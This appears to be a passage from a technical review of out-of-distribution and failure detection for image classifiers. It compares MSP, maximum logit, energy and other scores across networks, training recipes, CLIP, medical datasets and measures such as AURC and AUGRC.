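On CIFAR-10, switching from 32-bit to 64-bit arithmetic raised the transformer's AUROC by nine points without any change to the network. In 32-bit arithmetic, MSP seems to work much better on the convolutional network than on the transformer, but in 64-bit arithmetic it works slightly better on the transformer.

On CIFAR-100, rounding affected 30% of the transformer's scores but lowered AUROC by only 0.2 points. A tie between two correct answers doesn't affect AUROC, so rounding matters only when some wrong answers' scores also round to 1.

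Jaeger and colleagues recommend converting the logits to 64-bit numbers before softmax, or dividing them by a temperature first. A temperature of 2 turns leads of 18 and 25 into 9 and 12.5, which give different scores in 32-bit arithmetic. But with more than two classes, a temperature can change how other images rank, so only the 64-bit version gives MSP itself. Counting the images that score exactly 1 is a quick way to check whether an existing result has this problem.

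### How much rounding can explain

Jaeger and colleagues measured the effect on catching classification errors, not on detecting unfamiliar images. They warn that it applies to any MSP baseline on a vision transformer, including those in OOD research, but the loss there may differ in size. If the MSP rounds to 1 for a share $a$ of the familiar images and a share $b$ of the unfamiliar ones, these ties make up a share $ab$ of all pairs and can lower AUROC by at most $ab/2$. With $a$ at 80%, the loss is at most 2 points if $b$ is 5%, but it could reach 20 points if $b$ is 50%.

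Rounding also depends on the number of classes, because $\delta$ sums the contributions of all classes except the top one. If these other classes have equal logits, the top logit must exceed theirs by about 18.8 with ten classes and 23.5 with a thousand before a 32-bit score rounds to 1. ImageNet-1K classifiers should therefore be less prone to this rounding than CIFAR-10 classifiers with similar leads.

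Rounding can't explain much of what OpenOOD v1.5 found, because its main tests use ResNets. Switching from 32-bit to 64-bit arithmetic never raised AUROC by more than 0.06 points on the convolutional networks that Jaeger and colleagues tested, which included a ResNet-50. ASH beats MSP by more than ten points on ImageNet-1K far-OOD images. Results on transformers are less certain. In the experiments by Shijo and colleagues, the maximum logit's FPR95 on a Swin Transformer was six points lower than MSP's, and rounding could account for part of that gap if the softmax used 32-bit arithmetic.

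## The effect of the underlying classifier

MSP has no settings to tune, but its results depend heavily on the network that supplies the logits. Liu and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network on six out-of-distribution image datasets and found an average AUROC of 90.9% for MSP and 91.9% for the energy score. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* used the same six datasets with a different network, trained for high accuracy, and reports 93.4% for MSP and 94.5% for energy. The energy score leads by about one point on each network. Comparing the energy result from the second network with the MSP result from the first would give a lead of 3.6 points, most of it due to the change of network.

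OpenOOD avoids this error by running post-hoc detectors on the same trained classifiers. Even so, the detectors may rank differently on another classifier.

### Accuracy and the detection of new classes

*Open-Set Recognition*, by Sagar Vaze, Kai Han, Andrea Vedaldi and Andrew Zisserman, examines whether a well-trained ordinary classifier can match specialised methods. In most of its tests, the unfamiliar images come from classes left out of training. For example, a network learns 20 of the 200 Tiny ImageNet classes and has to reject images from the other 180.

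Vaze and colleagues compared MSP with two versions of ARPL, which learns a "reciprocal point" for each class to represent whatever is unlike that class. An image is treated as more familiar the farther its features lie from such a point. The second version, ARPL+CS, also trains on generated samples that resemble no class in particular. Across these methods and the standard tests, accuracy on the known classes correlated with AUROC on the new ones at 0.95. Part of this correlation probably arises because the tests differ in difficulty. Handwritten digits are easy to classify and new digits are easy to detect, while both tasks are hard on Tiny ImageNet.

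Correlations within a single test are better evidence. On ImageNet, the correlation across several architectures was 0.88 for new classes closely related to the familiar ones and 0.63 for more distant classes. Among ResNets alone, it was 0.99 and 1.00. A vision transformer did not fit the trend, but its pretraining had included some of the supposedly new classes.

### An undertrained baseline

Many papers on open-set recognition reported an AUROC of 57.7% for MSP on Tiny ImageNet. Vaze and colleagues traced this figure to networks trained for only 30 passes through the data. They then improved the training step by step, using standard techniques from image classification.

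| Change | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 100 passes, MSP | 64.3% | 68.9% |
| Same network, maximum logit | 64.3% | 69.6% |
| 200 passes, with updates that shrink smoothly | 77.7% | 74.8% |
| Random distortions of the training images | 79.8% | 76.6% |
| 600 passes | 82.5% | 78.2% |
| Smaller updates at the start | 82.5% | 78.4% |
| Label smoothing | 84.2% | 83.0% |
| Five networks combined | 85.3% | 84.0% |

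Replacing MSP with the maximum logit added 0.7 points, while better training of a single network added more than 13. The largest late gain came from label smoothing, which trains the network to give the correct class slightly less than full probability. The best amount of smoothing was zero on every dataset except Tiny ImageNet.

Vaze and colleagues also retrained two specialised methods with the improved recipe: ARPL+CS, described above, and OSRCI, which trains on synthetic images of unknown classes. The table gives the average AUROC over six standard tests.

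| Method | As published | With improved training |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 79.0% | 92.8% |
| Maximum logit | | 94.6% |
| OSRCI | 80.8% | 86.6% |
| ARPL+CS | 93.0% | 94.5% |

ARPL+CS led MSP by 14 points in the published results and by less than two after both had the better training. It had no lead over the maximum logit. OSRCI fell six points behind MSP. A third method, OpenHybrid, had a published average of 93.4%, but Vaze and colleagues could not reproduce it with their training, which was shorter than the 10,000 passes used for the original networks.

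The maximum logit was also competitive with ARPL on harder tests. It scored 79.3% on the more difficult of two sets of new bird species, compared with 75.5% for ARPL. On closely related ImageNet classes, ARPL was ahead by about one point.

One of Vaze and colleagues' own comparisons favours the maximum logit by giving it a better network, as earlier papers had done for specialised methods. They ran the maximum logit on a strong CIFAR-10 network and got 95.1% on the six collections that Liu and colleagues used. They compared this with published results for other detectors on ordinary networks, such as 91.9% for the energy score. The better network probably accounts for much of that lead.

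### Why more accurate networks might detect more

Vaze and colleagues give a theoretical reason, based on calibration, why more accurate classifiers should be better at detecting unfamiliar images. With unlimited training data, a network that minimises the usual loss is perfectly calibrated. If more accurate networks come closer to this ideal, their low probabilities should be a more reliable warning. The argument is suggestive at best, because calibration describes only familiar images.

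Their other explanation concerns the length of the feature vector. On an easy training image, the network can lower its loss by making the feature vector longer, which raises the correct class's logit. On a hard image, a longer vector may raise the wrong logits too, so training tends to keep it short. In an experiment on CIFAR-10, feature length grew much more during training for known classes than for new ones. New classes seem to behave like hard images, and a network trained for longer separates them better from easy ones.

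### Fifty-six versions of one network

Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tested the link between accuracy and detection using a single architecture. They collected 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet but in different ways, and ran 21 post-hoc detectors on each. The eight sets of out-of-distribution images ranged from near-OOD photographs to handwritten digits and artificial patterns.

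Over all networks and detectors, the rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC was only 0.04. The supplement to *One Model, Many Behaviors* gives a correlation of −0.04 between accuracy and FPR95, where lower is better. AUROC tends to rise with accuracy up to 76.2%, the accuracy of the original ResNet-50 (correlation 0.38), and then declines slightly (correlation −0.08). FPR95 falls and then rises over the same ranges.

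Most of the networks below 76% had adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network and usually lowers accuracy. The networks above 76% differ widely, as these examples from the supplement show. AUROC is averaged over all 21 detectors.

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (least accurate network) | 54.55% | 70.62% |
| Original ResNet-50 | 76.19% | 89.07% |
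| AugMix | 77.63% | 89.72% |
| MixUp | 77.55% | 84.13% |
| CutMix | 78.62% | 79.65% |
| A1 recipe | 80.14% | 84.65% |
| A1h recipe | 80.15% | 75.69% |
| TorchVision 2 recipe | 80.92% | 74.33% |

The A1 and A1h networks have almost the same accuracy, but their average AUROCs differ by nine points. The most accurate network has the second-lowest AUROC.

MixUp trains on blends of two images and their labels, and CutMix pastes part of one image into another. The TorchVision 2 recipe uses both, along with label smoothing and other techniques. *One Model, Many Behaviors* reports that training with MixUp, CutMix or the TorchVision 2 recipe compresses the network's features, so they vary less. The largest logits also fall within a narrower range, so those for familiar and unfamiliar images overlap more.

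The supplement also casts doubt on the calibration argument. Networks with larger calibration errors tended to have a slightly lower AUROC (correlation −0.17), but this trend came almost entirely from the adversarially trained networks. Among networks with newer training recipes, calibration had little or no relation to detection performance.

### Some detectors depend more on accuracy

A simple calculation helps explain why accuracy matters more for MSP than for some other scores. If the classifier labels a share $a$ of the familiar images correctly, then

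$$\text{AUROC} = a\,A_{\text{right}} + (1-a)\,A_{\text{wrong}}$$

where $A_{\text{right}}$ is the AUROC for separating correctly labelled familiar images from unfamiliar ones, and $A_{\text{wrong}}$ is the same for wrongly labelled familiar images. Krumpl and colleagues measured both. The last column shows the effect of raising accuracy from 60% to 80% if neither value changed.

| Detector | Correctly labelled | Wrongly labelled | Gain in AUROC |
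|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.7% | 67.7% | 4.6 points |
| KNN | 89.1% | 84.0% | 1.0 point |
| GRAM | 89.7% | 89.7% | None |

GRAM compares feature statistics at many layers with those of training images, and its scores are unrelated to whether the predicted label is correct. The calculation fits the observation that AUROC rises steeply with accuracy for MSP but only modestly for KNN.

Above 76% classifier accuracy, ReAct and SCALE decline the most, while GEN and GRAM hardly change. Krumpl and colleagues attribute 21% of the variation in AUROC to the interaction between detector and network, but only 7% to the choice of detector alone and 10% to the choice of network. They conclude that many detectors suit the ordinary training of the network they were developed on.

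SCALE nevertheless has the best average rank over the 56 networks, 5.2 out of 21, while MSP is in the lower part of the ranking. Anyone with an unusual network has reason to test SCALE before using it, but not to assume that MSP is better.

A detector's implementation can also affect its results. GRAM did far worse than MSP in OpenOOD v1.5, with an AUROC of 61.7% on ImageNet-1K near-OOD images. Krumpl and colleagues used an implementation closer to the original and found GRAM among the most consistent detectors, although they also used different test images.

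### Nine networks for plankton

Han, He and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Plankton Recognition*, provide some evidence that more accurate classifiers tend to be better at detection. They trained nine networks to recognise 54 classes of plankton and other marine life from Daya Bay in China, and used images from 26 related classes as near-OOD data. The three most accurate networks were all DenseNets, at about 96%, and the least accurate was a vision transformer, at 90.5%.

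Of the 20 detectors run on all nine networks, 15 had their best near-OOD result on a DenseNet. This is weak evidence that accuracy improves detection, because the eight convolutional networks differed by only 1.2 points in accuracy, and the DenseNets' shared design may matter more than their small lead. On far-OOD images, the maximum logit and the energy score did best on the transformer, even though it was the least accurate network.

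Han and colleagues report each detector only on the network where it scored highest, so ViM's near-OOD lead over MSP, 96.3% to 94.4%, comes from two different DenseNets. ViM's far-OOD leads are more convincing because both detectors used the same architecture. ViM scored 97.6% on bubbles and debris, four points above MSP, and nearly 100% on images unrelated to the sea, where MSP scored 87.6%.

### Accuracy gained in different ways

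These findings are easier to reconcile if the effect of extra accuracy on detection depends on how the network gained it. A network that has trained for only 30 passes has not yet learned many useful features, so further training can improve both classification and detection. The ResNets that Vaze and colleagues compared differ in size, and a larger network may also learn richer features. Krumpl and colleagues kept the size fixed and varied the training. Some of their recipes raised accuracy with methods that also compress the features or make the logits less informative.

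The classifier's effect also depends on the type of unfamiliar image. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* reports the effect of MixUp, which raised a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 95.5% to 95.8%. The table compares the network's average AUROC on the six other collections with the average over four open-set tests, in which related networks had to detect new classes.

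| Score | Other collections, ordinary training | Other collections, MixUp | New classes, ordinary training | New classes, MixUp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 93.4% | 87.8% | 88.9% | 89.1% |
| Maximum logit | 94.4% | 86.6% | 90.3% | 90.7% |
| Energy | 94.5% | 83.5% | 90.3% | 90.6% |

MixUp badly hurt detection of images from other collections but made almost no difference on the open-set tests. Vaze and colleagues relied mainly on open-set tests, which may be one reason they found such a consistent benefit from accuracy. It can't be the only reason, because Krumpl and colleagues found the same rise and fall on near-OOD images, though with smaller differences between networks.

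MixUp also reversed the ranking on the six other collections, where the energy score went from one point ahead of MSP to four points behind, although neither scoring formula had changed.

The paper also reports that more accurate classifiers tend to be better at detection on small datasets but worse on large ones. This is weak evidence about how accuracy relates to detection in general, because each trend line comes from only four training methods, two of which are versions of Outlier Exposure.

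### Training that helps one detector more than another

Zhang and colleagues found similar interactions when they tested networks trained with data augmentation, which alters training images to make them more varied. AugMix combines several distorted copies of the same image, PixMix blends abstract pictures into the training images, and RegMixup is a variant of MixUp. The table shows AUROC for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1K.

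| Training | MSP, near-OOD | ASH, near-OOD | MSP, far-OOD | ASH, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.0% | 78.2% | 85.2% | 95.7% |
| AugMix | 77.5% | 82.2% | 86.7% | 96.1% |
| PixMix | 76.9% | 78.9% | 85.6% | 92.2% |
| RegMixup | 77.0% | 78.5% | 86.3% | 95.4% |

On near-OOD images, AugMix raised MSP by 1.5 points, ReAct by 2.6 and ASH by 4.0, which widened ASH's lead over MSP from 2.2 points to 4.7. On far-OOD images, PixMix cut ASH's lead from 10.5 points to 6.5. On ImageNet-200 near-OOD images, RegMixup raised MSP by 0.8 points and lowered ASH by 3.0.

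ASH reached 82.2% on a network trained with AugMix, higher than SCALE's 81.4% on the ordinary network. But SCALE beat the version of ASH tested alongside it on the ordinary network. Comparing each detector's best published result would therefore credit ASH with a gain that came from AugMix.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that varied training images teach a network to rely on features of the object, so that incidental patterns in unfamiliar images activate it less. They did not test this idea, and it would not explain why PixMix hurts ASH on far-OOD images.

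### Transformers

OpenOOD v1.5 also includes two vision transformers, ViT-B and Swin-T. They label 81.1% and 81.6% of ImageNet-1K images correctly, compared with 76.2% for the ResNet-50. Zhang and colleagues expected this higher accuracy to improve detection but found no clear advantage. ASH and ReAct, the two best detectors on the ResNet-50, did much worse on the transformers, while relative Mahalanobis distance did much better.

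Zhang and colleagues suspect that most post-hoc detectors are too closely adapted to convolutional networks. One likely reason is that the last features of a ResNet are never negative, because they come from ReLU, whereas those of a transformer can be. Removing small activations or capping large ones may therefore have a different effect. Training could also contribute, since engineers often train transformers with MixUp and CutMix. Separating the effects of architecture and training would require transformers trained in many ways, as the 56 ResNets were. Krumpl and colleagues ran a preliminary version of this test, which they say confirms their main findings.

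### Four training objectives

A network's loss function also affects detection. *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş, 2026) compares ResNet-18 networks trained with four losses. Genç and colleagues ran each experiment five times and chose all training settings by accuracy on in-distribution validation images.

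Cross-entropy is the standard loss for training classifiers. With prototype loss, the network learns a central point for each class and pulls images towards their own class's point. Triplet loss compares three images at a time, two from one class and one from another. It penalises the network unless the two from the same class are closer together, by a set margin, than one of them is to the third image. Average precision loss trains the network to rank images of a class above all other images.

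| Dataset | Loss | Accuracy | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy | 95.0% | 88.2% | 91.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Prototype | 95.1% | 87.9% | 91.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Triplet | 93.6% | 88.9% | 92.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Average precision | 94.9% | 88.8% | 92.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Cross-entropy | 77.1% | 80.9% | 80.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Prototype | 78.2% | 80.0% | 79.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | Triplet | 69.0% | 77.0% | 80.5% |
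| CIFAR-100 | Average precision | 77.2% | 79.3% | 77.7% |
| ImageNet-200 | Cross-entropy | 86.7% | 83.5% | 91.2% |
| ImageNet-200 | Prototype | 86.1% | 80.8% | 89.7% |
| ImageNet-200 | Triplet | 68.1% | 74.4% | 84.7% |
| ImageNet-200 | Average precision | 86.7% | 82.5% | 90.5% |

Cross-entropy gives the most consistent results, although other losses beat it by up to 1.4 points on CIFAR-10. Accuracy again does not reliably predict how well a classifier detects OOD images. On CIFAR-100, prototype loss gives the most accurate classifier but lower AUROC than cross-entropy on both groups of images. Triplet loss is eight points less accurate than cross-entropy but matches its AUROC on far-OOD images.

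Genç and colleagues scored networks trained with triplet loss by the distance to the nearest training image, and those trained with cross-entropy loss by entropy, which measures how evenly the probabilities are spread over the classes. The results therefore compare combinations of loss and score, and some of the differences may come from the score.

### DINOv2 and CLIP

Large pretrained networks learn from much more varied images than an ImageNet classifier does. Zhang and colleagues compared three networks of the same size: an ordinary ImageNet-1K transformer, DINOv2, and CLIP, which learned to match images with text. DINOv2 needed one new layer, trained on ImageNet labels, to turn its features into logits, while CLIP needed no further training.

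DINOv2 beat the ordinary transformer in accuracy and in every detection test, on both near-OOD and far-OOD images, including when the detector had to accept familiar objects with blur or a new style. The added layer is probably important because it is trained on labels and can learn which features distinguish the familiar classes. Yang, Kar and colleagues had measured distances between DINOv2's features without any classifier, and this worked poorly on new classes of the same kind as the training images. DINOv2 may also have an advantage because its huge pretraining collection could include objects that count as new in the test.

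CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with short texts such as "a photo of a dog". It turns the image and each text into lists of numbers and takes the cosine of the angle between them as their similarity. Maximum concept matching, a detector designed for CLIP, uses these similarities as logits:

$$S_{\text{MCM}}(x) = \max_i \frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}$$

where $s_i$ is the similarity between the image and the text for class $i$, and $T$ is a temperature. As Zhang and colleagues point out, this is equivalent to MSP.

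Suppose a dog photograph has similarities of 0.28 to "dog", 0.20 to "car" and 0.18 to "truck", while a cat photograph has similarities of 0.24, 0.19 and 0.18 to the same classes. At a temperature of 1, the maximum softmax probability is 0.354 for the dog and 0.346 for the cat, so a threshold of 0.35 separates them. Because the similarities are so close together, the score depends almost entirely on the top class's average lead over the other classes, as ODIN's score does at a very high temperature.

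With CLIP, the operator's list of classes determines what counts as out-of-distribution. CLIP's training data almost certainly included many images of cats, so a cat is out-of-distribution only when the list omits it. Adding the text "a photo of a cat" to the list makes cats in-distribution without retraining.

In the OpenOOD comparison, CLIP was much better than the ordinary transformer on far-OOD images, but its near-OOD results were mixed. Zhang and colleagues could test only MSP and the maximum logit, because most other detectors don't work with CLIP in this form. They expect that detectors designed for CLIP could do better.

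*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* compares three ways to use CLIP: with class texts alone, with further training of the network, and with only a new final layer trained on labels. Only the version with a new final layer showed the same relationship between accuracy and detection as ordinary networks. For the other two, accuracy poorly predicted how well CLIP detected unfamiliar images.

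## Detecting a classifier's errors instead of unfamiliar classes

Most of the comparisons so far measured how well detectors separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones. Someone who relies on a classifier is usually more concerned with whether its answer is wrong. New classes cause some wrong answers, but a network can also confuse one familiar class with another. Jaeger and colleagues argue that papers typically present OOD detection as a way to catch a classifier's failures, but instead test whether detectors can identify images from a different dataset.

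Suppose the classifier of dogs, cars and trucks wrongly labels a pickup as a car, with logits of 10 for car, 9 for truck and 0 for dog. Trucks are a familiar class, so the usual test counts this image as in-distribution, and a detector scores better by accepting it. But a person who acts on the label would want the detector to reject it. Researchers also disagree about whether a detector should flag blurred images. In failure detection, the answer depends only on whether the label is right, so the detector should accept a blurred dog that the classifier labels correctly.

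Jaeger and colleagues count four research communities that study how to detect a classifier's failures: OOD detection, misclassification detection, selective classification (which lets a classifier decline to answer) and uncertainty estimation. Each has its own measures and baselines, so researchers rarely compare methods across communities. OOD researchers test almost exclusively on new classes, while the other three groups mostly use ordinary test images. Few of them test on familiar objects that look different from the training images, though these also cause errors in practice.

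### AURC

Jaeger and colleagues propose AURC as the common measure. Sort the inputs from the highest score to the lowest and accept them one at a time. After each step, compute the error rate among the inputs accepted so far, and then average these error rates:

$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{\text{errors among the } n \text{ highest-scoring inputs}}{n}$$

Suppose a classifier labels four inputs and, from highest score to lowest, its answers are correct, correct, wrong and correct. Accepting them one at a time in that order gives error rates of 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, and their average, the AURC, is 0.146. If the wrong answer has the lowest score instead, the error rates are 0, 0, 0 and 1/4, and AURC falls to 0.063. It can't reach zero because accepting all four inputs always includes the error.

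AURC therefore depends on the classifier's accuracy as well as on the ranking. Jaeger and colleagues consider this an advantage because some methods change the classifier. ConfidNet, for example, trains an extra network to predict the probability the classifier gives the correct class. Its designers reported that ConfidNet had a better AUROC for catching errors than MSP averaged over many runs with dropout, which switches off random neurons. But dropout also made the classifier more accurate, so there were fewer errors to catch. On CIFAR-100, AURC multiplied by 1,000 was 67.0 for MSP with dropout and 72.7 for ConfidNet, where lower is better.

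Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), from the same laboratory, later pointed out in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that AURC gives too much weight to the most confident errors. They proposed AUGRC, which at every step divides the number of accepted errors by the total number of inputs instead of by the number accepted. The table shows both measures for four inputs with one error.

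| Place of the error in the ranking | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.521 | 0.250 |
| Second | 0.271 | 0.188 |
| Third | 0.146 | 0.125 |
| Fourth | 0.063 | 0.063 |

Moving the error from second place to first adds 0.25 to AURC, while moving it from fourth to third adds only 0.08. Each step adds the same amount to AUGRC. On CIFAR-10, Traub and colleagues found a method with higher accuracy and a better ranking than its rival but a worse AURC. A few confident errors on images with ambiguous or incorrect labels caused the worse AURC.

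### The FD-Shifts study

Jaeger and colleagues built a benchmark called FD-Shifts from six datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, house numbers, tissue slides (CAMELYON), photographs from wildlife cameras (iWildCam) and ImageNet photographs in 13 broad classes. Besides ordinary test images, it covers three kinds of change:

- Sub-class shift brings in new varieties of a familiar class, such as a breed of ape that was not in the training data.
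- Corruption applies 15 kinds of damage, such as blur and noise, at five levels of severity.
- New-class shift uses either classes left out of training or images from another dataset.

They compared MSP with the maximum logit, entropy, several dropout-based scores, ConfidNet, and two other methods that learn a confidence score during training. They ran most of the scores on a convolutional network and a vision transformer, but tested Mahalanobis distance only on the transformer. They computed softmax with 64-bit numbers so that rounding did not put MSP at a disadvantage.

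The new-class tests exclude images from familiar classes that the classifier got wrong, so that a detector's score reflects how well it catches new classes and not how well it catches ordinary mistakes. The table gives AURC multiplied by 1,000, where lower is better. The networks differ in accuracy, so only scores on the same network can be compared fairly.

| Test | MSP, convolutional | Maximum logit, convolutional | MSP, transformer | Mahalanobis, transformer |
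|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, ordinary images | 62.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 | 188 |
| iWildCam, sub-class shift | 69.5 | 87.8 | 70.6 | 170 |
| iWildCam, new classes | 217 | 240 | 267 | 360 |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary images | 70.2 | 87.6 | 14.2 | 21.4 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted images | 289 | 312 | 69.0 | 83.4 |
| CIFAR-100, new classes from Tiny ImageNet | 321 | 270 | 255 | 222 |
| CIFAR-10, new classes from Tiny ImageNet | 198 | 191 | 208 | 185 |
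| House numbers, new classes from CIFAR-10 | 55.1 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 48.8 |

With the convolutional network, the maximum logit beat MSP on eight of the 11 new-class tests. On the other 12 tests, it tied MSP twice and did worse ten times. With the transformer, Mahalanobis distance did worse than MSP on all 12 of those tests. The two scores, which come from OOD research, were therefore useful for detecting new classes, the kind of failure that OOD researchers test, but not for detecting the other kinds.

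Jaeger and colleagues conclude that no method from the literature beat the softmax baselines across a realistic range of failures. They count MSP both with and without dropout as a baseline, and neither version was always better. Dropout improved AURC from 62.3 to 52.6 on ordinary iWildCam images with the convolutional network, but worsened it from 70.6 to 145 under sub-class shift with the transformer. Some newer methods did better on individual datasets. On ordinary tissue slides, ConfidNet had an AURC of 5.04, compared with 10.1 for plain MSP and 6.93 for MSP with dropout.

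When Traub and colleagues rescored the benchmark with AUGRC, the top three methods changed on five of the six datasets. No method consistently beat MSP, so the main conclusion still held.

### Medical images

*Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) reached a similar result with a different measure. It tested nine confidence scores on six image datasets, including chest X-rays, breast ultrasound scans, photographs of the retina and microscope images of kidney cells. All the test images were of the kinds the classifiers had trained on, so the only failures were ordinary misclassifications.

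They avoided measures such as AURC because a more accurate classifier does better on them even if its confidence scores are no better at finding errors. They instead used AUROC to measure how well the confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones, and they trained all the networks with the same amount of dropout. No method consistently beat the softmax probability of the predicted class. Combining several networks made the classifications more accurate but did not reliably make the remaining errors easier to detect. Tests with two further architectures gave the same result.

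One alternative, TrustScore, compares an image's distance from the predicted class with its distance from the nearest other class. It did well on some image collections but did much worse than softmax on kidney cells and chest X-rays, where the classes overlapped more in the network's features. A hospital that tested it only on a favourable collection would overestimate it.

Softmax was far from good enough, however. Its AUROC exceeded 75% on every collection, but at a threshold that sent 20% of correct answers to a doctor, it still missed a large share of the errors on most collections.

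Later evidence is mostly consistent with these studies. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reviews the literature and reports that elaborate scores rarely beat softmax baselines at detecting errors. In *ShiftGuard* (2026), adding a feature distance to confidence and entropy made error detection worse on a ten-class problem.

CANARY, a detector that Shin and Kim (2026) present in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, postdates the two benchmarks and is an exception to their finding that nothing beats softmax. Shin and Kim argue that MSP misses some changes in an image, because the image's features can change in many directions without affecting the largest probability. CANARY adds a measure of how typical the features are for the predicted class, and they chose all its settings using only familiar data. Across five networks, it matched or beat MSP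 in 382 of 385 tests under changed conditions, as measured by a version of AURC that subtracts the best value possible for the classifier. The gains were largest where MSP did badly, especially on natural changes such as unusual photographs and artistic renditions.

### Where the maximum logit gets its lead

*ImageNet-OOD* tests the same detectors on the same 13 networks for both tasks. In its failure-detection test, a detector should accept the ImageNet photographs that the network labels correctly and reject mislabelled ones and photographs of new classes. The table gives AUROC for two sets of new classes: ImageNet-OOD, which closely matches ImageNet in style, and OpenImage-O, which comes from another source.

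| Detector | New classes, ImageNet-OOD | Failures, ImageNet-OOD | New classes, OpenImage-O | Failures, OpenImage-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 79.8% | 86.9% | 84.6% | 90.0% |
| Maximum logit | 80.5% | 84.1% | 87.9% | 89.2% |
| Energy | 79.9% | 83.1% | 87.6% | 88.5% |
| ViM | 79.8% | 82.5% | 88.9% | 88.7% |
| ASH-B | 79.5% | 81.0% | 90.1% | 88.3% |

MSP is the best of the nine detectors on every failure test in the paper. ASH-B leads it by 5.5 points at detecting the new classes in OpenImage-O, but trails it by 1.7 points when the detector must also reject inputs the network misclassifies.

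The maximum logit is 0.7 points ahead of MSP on one task and 2.8 points behind on the other, even though both require it to reject ImageNet-OOD images. *ImageNet-OOD* explains this reversal by comparing how the two scores rank three groups of images. The scores rank images from the new classes almost identically, and MSP ranks correctly labelled photographs slightly higher. They differ clearly only on mislabelled photographs, which the maximum logit ranks as more familiar than MSP does.

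The mislabelled pickup shows how this happens. Its logits of 10, 9 and 0 give an MSP of 0.73 but a maximum logit of 10, which is high because the image strongly resembles two classes. Accepting the pickup because of its high maximum logit counts as correct in a test for new classes, since the object is familiar, but as an error in a test for failures, since the label is wrong.

Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, found the same pattern with the energy score. They trained ResNet-50 networks on 200 ImageNet classes and used nature photographs as the unfamiliar images. Energy beat MSP on the usual OOD test. But when they compared only the images the networks classified correctly with the nature photographs, AUROC was 94.1% for energy and 94.2% for MSP. For separating correct predictions from incorrect ones,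 AUROC was 82.1% for energy and 90.4% for MSP.

This explanation doesn't cover every gain over MSP. Jaeger and colleagues had removed the mislabelled familiar images from their new-class tests, and the maximum logit still did best in most of those tests. Xia and Bouganis also found that energy was slightly better than MSP at separating new classes from correct answers, averaging 92.1% against 91.0% over nine unfamiliar collections.

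### Finding new classes as a separate aim

Some systems do need to find new classes rather than mistakes. *ImageNet-OOD* gives the example of systems that keep learning after deployment and must recognise which images need a new category. Similarly, researchers looking for unrecorded species in a wildlife survey have little use for a detector that mostly flags blurry photos of deer. For that purpose, the detector should rank a deer as familiar even when the classifier mislabels it, and the ordinary OOD test measures the right thing.

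To avoid every kind of wrong answer, a system must detect both mistakes on familiar classes and images from new classes, so the better detection method depends on how common new classes are. If all wrong answers are equally harmful, the overall AUROC is the average of the AUROCs for mistakes and for new classes, weighted by how often each occurs. With the averages from Xia and Bouganis, energy has a higher overall AUROC than MSP only if new classes make up more than about 89% of the images that should be rejected. Their classifier mislabelled 19% of familiar images, so roughly 60% of all the images it received would have to be unfamiliar. That 60% would be lower for a more accurate classifier, or if accepting a new class did more harm than an ordinary mistake.

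### Scores that serve both aims

Xia and Bouganis designed a score, SIRC, that keeps MSP's ability to catch mistakes and adds information about unfamiliar features. It combines MSP with a second score $S_2$, such as the negative of ViM's residual, which is low for images with unusual features:

$$S_{\text{SIRC}}(x) = -\big(1 - S_{\text{MSP}}(x)\big)\left(1 + e^{-(S_2(x) - a)/\sigma}\right), \qquad a = \mu - 3\sigma$$

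$\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of $S_2$ on familiar images. For an image with typical features, the exponential is about 0.05, so the ranking depends almost entirely on MSP. The exponential grows quickly once $S_2$ falls more than three standard deviations below the mean.

Suppose one image has an MSP of 0.9 and typical features, and its SIRC score is −0.10. A second image has an MSP of 0.6 and typical features, and scores −0.42. A third also has an MSP of 0.9, but its $S_2$ is five standard deviations below the mean, so it scores −0.84. The third image ranks last under SIRC, although it ties for first under MSP.

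The table shows the share of images that each score wrongly accepts at the threshold that accepts 95% of the correct answers. The unfamiliar column is an average over nine collections.

| Score | Mistakes accepted | Unfamiliar images accepted |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 52.1% | 43.3% |
| Energy | 69.8% | 35.3% |
| ViM | 78.1% | 38.1% |
| SIRC (MSP and residual) | 52.1% | 35.0% |
| SIRC (entropy and residual) | 54.0% | 30.1% |

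SIRC matched energy on unfamiliar images without accepting more mistakes than MSP. It was also less sensitive to a bad second score. On frames from colonoscopy videos, the residual did worse than chance. ViM, which adds the residual directly to the energy score, accepted 44.6% of these frames, compared with 14.2% for energy alone. SIRC accepted 18.1%, close to the 17.6% for entropy alone.

But its advantage depends on the network. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) tested SIRC on mixtures of familiar and unfamiliar images from the OpenOOD collections. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 and tested with far-OOD images, the version with MSP and the residual lowered AURC (times 1,000) from 368 to 355. For a transformer trained on ImageNet, it raised AURC from 98 to 103.

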